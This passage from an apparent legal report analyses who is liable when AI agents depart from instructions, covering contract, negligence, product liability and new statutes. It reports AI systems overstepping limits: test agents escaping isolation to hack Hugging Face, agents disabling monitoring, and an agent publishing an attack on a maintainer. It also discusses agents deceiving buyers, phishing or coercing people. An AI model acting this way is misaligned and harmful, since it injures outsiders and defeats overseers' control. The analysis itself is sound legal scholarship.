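Most of these rules depend on what somebody knew or should have known, so they are hard to apply when software made the deal and nobody was watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) addressed this problem in a cryptocurrency dispute. Quoine ran an exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using a fully automated program. In 2017 Quoine failed to update some critical systems, so its software could no longer fetch outside market prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. B2C2's program then made 13 sales to two other users at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

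Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because B2C2 knew or should have known that the buyers were mistaken about the price. The majority rejected this argument. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) explains that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it did exactly what it was programmed to do, so the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the appeal court also considered what the programmer knew from then until the contract was formed.

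The extension matters because a programmer can write a program without meaning to exploit anyone and later learn that it is doing so. B2C2 could have lost if its programmer had designed the software to exploit mistaken buyers, or had discovered such a mistake and left the program running, but the evidence showed neither. Quoine produced an email that the programmer sent the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that the email showed at most what he thought after learning of the trades, when the contracts already existed. The majority also found that the buyers had been wrong about how the platform would work rather than about a term of the contract, so the common-law doctrine of mistake did not apply anyway.

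Jonathan Mance, a former British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have understood. He thought any such trader would have recognised a fundamental computer failure at once, and that reversing the trades would not have harmed B2C2 or anyone else.

The majority's test does not transfer well to AI agents. No programmer decided how a language model would reply to a businessman in Switzerland, so asking what the programmer knew would not help. Cheong and Zou, law professors in Sydney, point out that the majority left this harder problem unresolved. They describe Harsimar Dhanoa's proposal to focus on what the contracting party knew, particularly if it chose a ready-made tool. Vincent Ooi would put the risk on whoever deploys the software, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit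 an obvious mistake.

Ooi's proposal and Mance's test both resemble Article 8. Both are practical because a court can compare the deal with what a reasonable person would have noticed, even if no human on either side read it at the time. The Model Law does not fully settle the matter. UNCITRAL considered a rule under which a party's state of mind could be inferred from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party used it, but left this to judges.

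In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against an airline that had tried to blame its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets on that basis. The airline refused the refund because its actual policy excluded applications after travel. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, no different from a static page.

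The result looks like Article 7, but Moffatt won in tort, not contract. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that someone reasonably relied on a careless false statement and lost money as a result. The chatbot had linked to a page containing the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It awarded C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Moffatt would have received roughly the same amount if the chatbot's statement had been an enforceable promise.

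The legal basis could matter in other cases, because a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might defeat a negligence claim, but its care would be irrelevant under Article 7. Air Canada also tried to rely on its standard terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal did not decide how far such terms can protect a company.

### The Davos sponsorship under Articles 7 and 8

Suppose a country had enacted both articles and its law governed the sponsorship. Assume also that the businessman was acting for the event's organisers and thought he was exchanging messages with a person.

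Under Article 5, Heyneman cannot escape the deal merely because he was asleep when the agent accepted it. He and the organisers had not agreed on a procedure for automated actions, so Article 7 attributes the acceptance to whoever was using the system for that purpose. This was almost certainly Heyneman, who had set the agent its task and would have got the speaking slot. Shortwave operated the service but had no interest in appearing at Davos. Heyneman's surprise at the sponsorship does not affect attribution.

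He has a good argument on the first condition of Article 8. He had asked for a speaking slot, the price was more than he could pay, and he would presumably have refused it if the agent had asked. The organisers could reply that anyone who sends software out overnight to negotiate should expect it to agree to a price. That reply would be strong if the fee had been 300 francs, but it is much weaker at 24,000, and weaker still if he had ruled out spending or if the service had led him to believe that it would check with him first.

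Heyneman would probably fail on the second condition. The organisers had negotiated at length with what seemed to be a company representative, who then agreed to buy something companies buy. A sponsorship at that price does not suggest a malfunction the way a trade at 250 times the market rate does. Heyneman's later message that he did not have the money cannot show what the organisers knew when the agent accepted, just as the programmer's email could not in *Quoine*. Unless they already had reason to think his company could not afford it, Article 8 would not help him. He would owe the money, subject to any defence under ordinary contract law, and would have to see what he could recover from Shortwave.

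If the organisers had known they were dealing with an AI agent, Articles 5 and 7 and the first condition of Article 8 would still produce the same results. Only the second condition would be affected. It requires that the organisers knew, or ought to have known, that Heyneman did not expect this particular deal. Knowing that the negotiator is software does not by itself meet that requirement, because many people use AI agents to buy things. If disclosure alone were enough, nobody could safely sell to an agent that identified itself, which would defeat the purpose of a law meant to make automated contracts dependable.

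But knowing that they are dealing with software does change what the organisers can reasonably assume. If they believe a founder typed "agreed", they can assume he considered the price, but if they know software typed it, they can't be sure anyone did. Here, a request for a speaking slot or a coffee had turned into a five-figure purchase by a very small company, and the organisers could have asked Heyneman to confirm it with one message. On these facts he would have a real chance of escaping the sponsorship, although a court could still decide against him. He ought to win if the agent had mentioned during the negotiation that its user had no budget, and to lose if it had only bought a 40-franc lunch ticket, because no reasonable seller would stop to check a purchase that small.

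The organisers would also find it harder to establish apparent authority, because they could no longer claim they thought they were reading Heyneman's own words. Users can therefore benefit from agents that identify themselves as AI. Sellers who suspect they are dealing with an AI agent gain little by not asking, because the second condition also covers what they should have known.

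## Who pays when a departure injures someone else?

Heyneman, who lost money over Davos, had chosen to use an agent, but many of the people an agent can injure have not, and they have no contract with anyone involved. Suppose a company that manages rented flats tells its AI agent to cut the energy bill. On a freezing night, the agent switches off the heating in an empty flat. The pipes burst and water ruins the flat below, whose owner slips on the wet floor and breaks her wrist. Her losses total $150,000. No sensible person would read "cut the energy bill" as permission to let the pipes freeze, so switching off the heating was a departure from the agent's instructions.

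The neighbour could sue the management company (the user), the firm that sells the agent (the deployer) or the developer of the underlying model. She might argue that one of them was careless, that the management company must answer for its agent as it would for an employee, or that the agent was a defective product.

### Carelessness by the user or deployer

To win in negligence, the neighbour must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it through its own carelessness, and that the harm was foreseeable. The management company might have been careless by giving the agent unlimited access to the heating, ignoring earlier trouble, or never checking what the agent was doing. The company is unlikely to contest the duty of care after a flood, but it would if she had lost only money, because American courts usually do not let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence.

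A well-known way to judge whether a defendant should have taken a precaution comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. According to Judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

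Suppose the management company could have required staff to approve every request to switch off heating in freezing weather. Two hundred requests a winter, at $10 of staff time each, would cost $2,000. If the chance of a flood without this check is 4% a winter and the loss would be $150,000, the expected loss is $6,000. The company saved $2,000 by exposing its neighbours to an expected loss three times as large, so it was negligent. But requiring approval for all 60,000 thermostat changes a winter, at $1 each, would cost $60,000, and the company could reasonably decide against it.

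Strictly, the burden should be compared with the risk the precaution removes. If staff would catch only half the dangerous requests, the check is worth $3,000, which is still more than it costs. If they approve everything without reading, it is worth almost nothing. Yao acknowledges that users may become habituated to confirmation prompts, so a defendant could argue that one more prompt would have made no difference. The neighbour would do better to argue that the system should have had a minimum temperature the agent could not override, which costs very little and does not depend on anyone paying attention.

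Courts rarely have figures this neat, and juries mostly decide what a reasonable person would have done. P is especially hard for an outsider to estimate because the deployer holds most of the records of earlier incidents.

Foreseeability can also be difficult to establish, because a developer cannot predict exactly what a model will do with a new input and a user cannot predict every step the agent will take. But American courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise sequence of events, and burst pipes are a familiar result of turning off the heating in January. Yao cites the legal scholar Anat Lior's broader argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even when particular failures are not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but points out that it does not show how to divide the blame among several defendants.

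### Employees, contractors and frolics

If a caretaker employed by the management company had carelessly switched off the heating, the company would probably have to pay even if it had trained and supervised the caretaker well. To establish vicarious liability, the neighbour would have to prove that the caretaker committed a tort, was an employee, and was acting within the scope of the job.

The company would usually not be liable if the person at fault was an independent contractor rather than an employee. The main difference is who controls how the work is done. An employer can tell a caretaker which valves to turn and in what order, whereas a customer asks a heating firm for a working boiler and leaves the method to the firm. Exceptions include unusually dangerous work, and a customer who carelessly picks an incompetent contractor is liable for that carelessness. The injured person can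 normally sue the contractor as well.

Even an employer can avoid vicarious liability if the employee was on a "frolic of his own", a phrase from the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834). A delivery driver who goes two streets out of the way for coffee and hits a cyclist has made only a minor deviation, called a detour, and the employer is still liable. A driver who abandons the deliveries and spends the afternoon driving to the beach is on a frolic, and the employer is not vicariously liable for an accident on the way. Courts consider the distance, time and purpose of the deviation, and many cases fall between these two examples.

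These rules can serve as an analogy for deciding how far a user's responsibility for an AI agent should extend, though they do not apply directly because AI agents are neither employees nor contractors.

### A defective design or warning

A product liability claim mainly concerns the agent, not how the management company used it. The neighbour must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that it was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused her injury. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect, where one item differs from the intended design, rarely fits software because every customer gets much the same copy.

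Many states require a claimant alleging a design defect to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Some instead allow a claim if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The neighbour could propose the fixed minimum temperature, or a confirmation step that the agent could not skip. The court would then weigh the costs and benefits of that alternative much as Hand did, so "strict" liability for a design can resemble liability for negligence.

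A warning is defective if it leaves out a foreseeable risk that reasonable instructions could have reduced. The neighbour would never have seen the warning, so she must also show that it would have changed what the management company did.

American courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims in May 2025 to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. American product liability law also generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law, which makes it hard to make a developer pay for something like the Davos sponsorship, which caused no injury or property damage.

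### Four questions for the log

Yao uses the rules on contractors and frolics to work out who should pay for an agent's act. A court would classify the particular harmful step, not the whole incident, by answering four questions from the interaction log:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
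3. Did the step fall within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by doing something irreversible, legally consequential, harmful to outsiders or beyond the user's ordinary environment?

If the agent used unauthorised means to achieve the user's goal, the court applies the control test. A user who specified only the goal resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, and is not automatically responsible for the means. Liability should fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent the freedom to choose its means. The user may share the blame if they approved the means or knowingly gave the agent blanket authority.

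The flood fits this description. The agent's objective was to save energy, which turning off the heating does, and it had permission to control the thermostat. It didn't ask anyone before taking a step that could harm outsiders. So the neighbour's strongest claims would be against the firms that built the agent, unless the management company had told the agent to turn the heating off or had dismissed a warning about frost.

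The result changes if the agent substituted its own objective, which Yao calls autonomous drift and treats as a frolic. The user is no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for designing a system that could drift without a mechanism to correct it. The main example, based on *Garcia* and a related case, is a companion chatbot that gradually moves from ordinary conversation to encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm, although the user never asked for this.

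A fourth-question violation shows that the agent should have asked for confirmation, but it does not decide between these two outcomes. A user can relax that requirement by switching on an autonomous mode, and may bear more of the blame if that choice was informed. But Yao would not treat a setting such as "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent and publish damaging claims about someone.

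That example is close to a real incident. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly let it find bugs, submit code, answer comments and write a blog, with very little direction and no review before publication. Yao divides the incident into stages. The agent began with a delegated task, drifted when it turned the rejection into a personal attack, and then published the attack through a blog it had permission to use.

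This division is awkward because a draft harms nobody until someone publishes it. The maintainer suffered one injury, and a court would have to decide whether it came from a frolic or from careless blogging. Yao ultimately makes the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. That seems right, but a court could reach the same answer through ordinary negligence without classifying the agent's behaviour.

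Answering the four questions also requires a reliable log, and the firm that keeps it is often the one facing the claim. Yao would let a court draw adverse inferences from missing or selective records, or require the firm that controlled them to disprove the claimant's case. Without a rule like this, a deployer could improve its legal position by recording less.

### When a worse departure helps the user

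In a second version of the flood, the management company gives its agent the same broad access and ignores the same warnings, but the log shows that the agent had stopped working on the energy bill. It turned off the heating as part of a campaign against a tenant who had complained about it. In the first version, the company may share the blame for giving the agent too much freedom. In the second, on Yao's account, the agent was on a frolic and the company's responsibility "detaches entirely", even though the agent behaved worse, the company was just as careless and the neighbour's flat suffered the same damage.

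The rule makes more sense for human employees. A driver who goes to the beach is pursuing personal interests, the employer gains nothing from the trip, and the cyclist can still sue the driver. An AI agent has no off-duty time and no money to pay a judgment. Yao addresses this by making the developer liable, which works if the developer can pay and product liability covers the loss. If the management company had built the agent from a free model whose developer no longer exists, the neighbour could be left with nobody to sue.

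The companion chatbot example obscures the problem because the user was also the victim, so relieving the user of responsibility takes nothing away from anyone else. It does matter when the agent injures an outsider, and it could make users less careful. They are often in the best position to notice that an agent has departed from its instructions, but they would have less reason to check.

The frolic rule is better read as ending only *vicarious* liability, which removes much of the difficulty. An employer who carelessly hires or supervises a driver can still be negligent even if the driver's trip to the beach was a frolic. The management company would also remain liable for ignoring warnings, however strange the agent's aims had become. Yao refers to the user's "vicarious liability" when introducing the rule, which supports this narrower reading, but later concludes that the companion user's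 liability "detaches completely".

Courts have also held employers liable for conduct that did nothing to serve them. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, flooding and partly sinking it. A federal appeals court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of its activity. The same reasoning could apply to AI agents, since anyone who puts them to work takes on a known risk that they will sometimes do bizarre things. A more bizarre act is not an obvious reason to shift the loss to someone else. A Rhode Island bill would instead judge the agent's conduct as though a person had done it.

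No court has adopted the four questions, and Yao describes the framework as a proposal not yet tested against actual judgments. The questions are probably most useful for organising the evidence. The second is an especially unreliable test of liability because the answer depends so much on what the agent wrote down. If the agent had logged a single sentence claiming that the campaign against the tenant would eventually save energy, the campaign could count as an unauthorised means rather than a frolic.

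### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars a defendant from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

Under the statute, the neighbour must still prove negligence, a defective product or some other claim to hold a defendant liable, and defendants keep every other defence. They can dispute causation, for example with evidence that the boiler had already failed and the pipes would have frozen anyway. They can contest foreseeability, as a model developer might if the deployer had connected its model to heating controls without telling anyone. They can also offer evidence of other people's comparative fault. For example, a deployer could show that the management company had disabled the minimum temperature.

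A user in California who argued that the agent was on a frolic would come very close to the argument AB 316 forbids. "The agent abandoned my task and did this by itself" sounds like a claim that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The user may still argue that "no reasonable user could have foreseen this", although the same log might be the evidence for both arguments. Courts will have to decide how much the wording matters. An independent person's deliberate act can sometimes relieve those earlier in the causal chain of liability, and AB 316 will most plausibly stop defendants from treating an agent's choice like such an act. It will do less to help a claimant who cannot show what the defendant should have done differently.

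### Dividing an award

Comparative fault lets a jury assign each party a percentage of the blame. If it assigns 50% to the management company, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the developer, their shares of the neighbour's $150,000 loss are $75,000, $45,000 and $30,000. If the neighbour was also at fault, for example by ignoring water coming through the ceiling for hours, the court would reduce her award. In some states she would get nothing if her share of the fault passed about half.

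The percentages matter even more if a defendant cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so if the management company is bankrupt, the neighbour collects a total of $75,000 from the other two. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $150,000 from any defendant able to pay it, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares.

California combines the two rules. Defendants are generally jointly liable for economic losses such as repairs and medical bills, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain. If $100,000 of the neighbour's loss is economic and $50,000 is not, she can recover the whole $100,000 from the deployer and developer, plus their 30% and 20% shares of the $50,000, for a total of $125,000. Although she did nothing wrong, she bears the remaining $25,000.

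In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between the driver and Tesla. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Electrek's coverage, describes the crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

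In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a crash, even though the driver was plainly not watching the road. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, which implies a total of roughly $130 million, with about $87 million attributable to the driver. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the percentages did not reduce that amount.

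The verdict may change on appeal. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court applied that multiple to Tesla's $43 million share, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $129 million. Autopilot was not an AI agent as this report uses the term, and McGee was in the driver's seat throughout. Someone who delegates a task to an agent and goes to bed has less opportunity to intervene, which might increase the maker's share of the liability, though a jury could also blame the user for leaving the agent unsupervised.

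### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment intended to isolate them and hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on July 21 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The agents were being tested, but no one could sensibly read the test as permission to attack a real company. Responsibility is easier to trace than in the flood, because OpenAI trained the models, set up the test and gave the agents their task. Since OpenAI was both the user and the developer, it would make little difference to who pays whether the intrusion was an unauthorised means or a substituted goal.

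California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's two main claims are public nuisance and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Boone reports that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them. The state also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive.

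Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and his argument concentrates on OpenAI's decisions beforehand. His office alleges that the company tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when it experiments with models, and it ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI officials acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company then obstructed the investigation.

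If OpenAI knew by July that agents had already escaped, it would be hard for the company to argue that another escape was unthinkable, even if nobody could have predicted Hugging Face as the target. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure may support an order to change the company's practices now, but it cannot by itself show what the company knew in July.

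OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. These improvements may help OpenAI argue against a broad court order. Pointing to the same problem at other laboratories helps less on foreseeability, because a danger known throughout an industry is easier to foresee. As of early December 2026, the case is pending and the state's allegations are unproved.

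AB 316 may have little effect on this case. It concerns AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that the plaintiff is the state and the injured party is Hugging Face. But the state does not rely heavily on the statute, because it accuses OpenAI of its own unsafe testing and misleading statements, not of responsibility for the agents' wrongdoing. Whether anyone broke criminal hacking law is a separate question.

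Smalley reports that the state wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost through its practices, and to pay $2,500 for each violation of the law. The state's claim is also not mainly for compensation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would come to only $200,000. The total could be far higher if a court counted violations differently, for example by the number of customers a statement misled. Hugging Face could bring its own negligence claim for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage.

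### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, applies from December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers of defective products liable regardless of fault, though a claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the directive expressly covers software, including AI.

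The directive gives claimants considerable help with proof. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it may presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court may presume causation. It can also presume a defect, causation or both where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. In the flood, a log showing that the agent had turned off the heating when the temperature was below freezing might be enough for a presumption of defect, whether or not the agent was on a frolic. The manufacturer would then have to rebut that presumption.

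A deployer can be a manufacturer under these rules. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The management company would not become a manufacturer just by using the agent internally. Likewise, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), an Austrian practitioner's guide, an accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer but remains liable for errors under the ordinary rules. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity.

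The directive's limits on the kinds of damage it covers matter at least as much as its help with proof. It covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The owner of the flooded flat could therefore claim for her injured wrist and damaged floor. Heyneman could not claim the price of a sponsorship, and the software maintainer could not claim for damage to his reputation alone.

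Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise while the product is under their control, for example because they failed to provide a security update. This rule suits AI agents, since a deployer can change how an agent behaves long after the customer bought it. The directive covers products that came onto the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this date is a correction of the original text. Older products remain under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a later update or substantial modification may bring them under the new ones. An agent on sale since the summer might therefore come under the new rules when its deployer replaces the model.

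Some manufacturers will have a development-risk defence, which protects them if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Germany keeps this defence and Finland excludes it. A manufacturer would probably struggle to use it now for the general tendency of agents to exceed their instructions, because that tendency is widely known. It would have a better argument if the behaviour had a newly discovered cause.

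A directive has to become national law before people can rely on it against a private company, and many governments are late. In August 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts and seven had taken early steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished. Januschewsky reports that its parliament passed the law on October 8 and that it was officially published on October 27. Austria's justice ministry had only a consultation draft, and the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

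At least four of the 27 EU states have therefore finished writing the directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, the neighbour would have to use the old product liability law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. If that was not enough, she might have a claim against the state for its delay, but this is a poor substitute for suing the company that sold the agent.

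In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and by letting courts presume a causal link in some circumstances. That could have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, so national negligence rules still govern those claims.

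The Hugging Face intrusion has revived the argument. The Product Liability Directive may not cover an agent that a company is still testing, because the agent may be neither on the market nor in service. The directive also compensates only individuals, and Hugging Face is a company. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate over responsibility for harm that agents cause during testing and before commercial release.

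Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants an act that covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari opposed more regulation, saying the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But the AI Act works mainly through duties on companies and fines from regulators, and those fines do not compensate the company whose servers the agents broke into.

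## Should the law judge an agent's conduct as if a person had done it?

The owner of the flooded flat could sue for negligence without proving what anyone was thinking, but many other wrongs require a state of mind. Suppose a car dealer has an AI agent sell a used van, and the agent tells a buyer that the van has never been in an accident. The agent had read the dealer's files, which describe a serious crash. If a salesman had done this, the buyer could sue him for fraud, which generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant the buyer to rely on it. But the dealer never saw the message, and the developer did not know about the van. Both can say that they intended nothing and that software cannot intend anything. The buyer may still have a claim for breach of contract or a careless misstatement, but fraud can bring punitive damages,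 and it is harder for a seller to disclaim liability for it in the small print.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that a business might escape liability for a wrong by having software commit it. They reason that many areas of law, including free speech, copyright and criminal law, make liability depend on what someone intended, and that AI programs, at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way that humans do. They think nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

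They do not conclude that the program should answer for itself. People use AI programs, and the programs affect other people, so the question is which people should answer for the risk.

Courts already have two ways to judge conduct when they cannot tell what a person intended, or when a company has no single mind. They can ascribe an intention, as when someone acts knowing that an injury is substantially certain to result and the court treats the injury as intended. Or they can ignore intentions and compare the conduct with an external standard, as they do in negligence and in contract cases such as *Lucy v. Zehmer*.

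The remaining premise concerns why some rules require a real state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), an online threats case, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker had some understanding that the words were threatening. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of being misjudged. Ayres and Balkin argue that such rules protect human liberty, and that a program has no liberty and cannot be frightened into silence.

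So where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would hold the people who design, maintain and deploy AI to a standard of reasonableness. If a human doing the work would face a higher standard, as a trustee does, a company using AI for it would face that standard too. The buyer of the van would not have to show that anybody lied. The dealer would be liable if a reasonable dealer would have checked what the agent was telling customers. The developer would be liable if a reasonable developer would have done more to prevent false statements.

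The premise about liberty is the weakest, because liability for a program's conduct still burdens people. A developer that is liable for every careless falsehood about a politician may train its model to refuse to discuss politicians. Ayres and Balkin reply that readers' interest in receiving information does not protect a human who knowingly defames a public figure. That is true, but readers could still lose information when the standard falls from knowledge to carelessness.

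They also suggest that courts presume AI programs intend the "reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of their actions. Read literally, this goes further than the rule for people. A caretaker who carelessly turns off the heating in January does not intend the flood when the pipes freeze and burst, even if it was foreseeable.

### Rhode Island's bill, clause by clause

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill known as H 8052, would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only when the AI system itself behaved wrongly by human standards. Ayres and Balkin, by contrast, would not hold a careful developer liable.

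The bill covers any AI system. A developer is anyone who trains a system or adjusts a trained one by exposing it to more data (fine-tuning). To recover from a developer, an injured person must show that the system caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. Because of that phrase, a developer cannot ask for the more lenient standard that courts apply to children.

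The injured person must also show that the user did not intend the conduct or negligently cause it, and that the same is true of any intermediary that modified the system or built software around it. If the car dealer told the agent to hide the crash, or ignored complaints about earlier lies, the new liability does not apply and the buyer must rely on existing law.

The bill excludes defamation, so it would not help the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post. Ayres and Balkin would approve of not comparing the agent to a person in defamation cases, but not of leaving the victim without a new remedy. They think a language model that invents a criminal record for someone is more like a badly designed product than a reckless journalist.

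For torts that require a state of mind, H 8052 creates a rebuttable presumption. If the jury finds that a person who acted as the system did, in similar circumstances, would more likely than not have had the required state of mind, it must presume that the system had it too. A salesman who had read the crash report and then denied the crash would have known he was lying, so the jury must presume that the agent knew. The presumption stands until the developer persuades the jury that it is wrong, whereas some American presumptions disappear once the defendant produces any contrary evidence.

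To do that, the developer needs evidence about the particular case, because the bill rules out the defence that AI systems are incapable of mental states. If the log showed that the crash report had failed to load, for example, the agent would be in the same position as a salesman who had never seen the report.

The developer escapes liability if it proves either of two defences. The first is that the system met the standard of care that applies to humans who perform the same function. The second is that the injury resulted from a "capabilities failure", in which the system performed worse than the user intended or could reasonably have expected, but did nothing that would be a tort or crime if a sound adult did it.

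### Weil's case for the bill

In *The Case for AI Liability*, Gabriel Weil (2025), a law professor at Touro University, describes a user who asks an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. The user is not at fault. To win against the developer, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Weil argues that if the user and any intermediaries are innocent, "the buck should stop with the model developer".

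In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, Weil (2025) argues that negligence law looks at too few of a defendant's choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, by looking for a well-established safety practice that the developer neglected. He thinks they are unlikely to consider whether anyone should have released such a system when nobody knew how to make it reliably safe. He also thinks product liability's similar test for design defects adds little.

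The argument is partly about incentives. Suppose a new safety technique would cost a developer $1 million and prevent $3 million of harm to strangers, but no other company uses it yet. A developer that is liable only for neglecting established practices has little reason to pay for the technique, while one that must pay for the harm even if it followed those practices saves $2 million by adopting it.

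Weil would leave misuse to existing law, partly for political reasons. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Weil says that opponents can easily compare liability for misuse to suing a knife manufacturer over a stabbing, but that making a company pay is easy to defend when its system does something the user never intended.

The bill, H 8052, would give Weil only part of what he wants. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an agent that deceives and coerces people into joining a drug trial, which injures 100 of them. At $100,000 each, ordinary compensation would be $10 million. Suppose a jury also found that deploying the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, more than any company could pay afterwards. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would add that amount in punitive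 damages, or $20 million for each injured participant. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to approve such a large multiple of the compensation. H 8052 would not change either rule.

### What changed from the 2025 version

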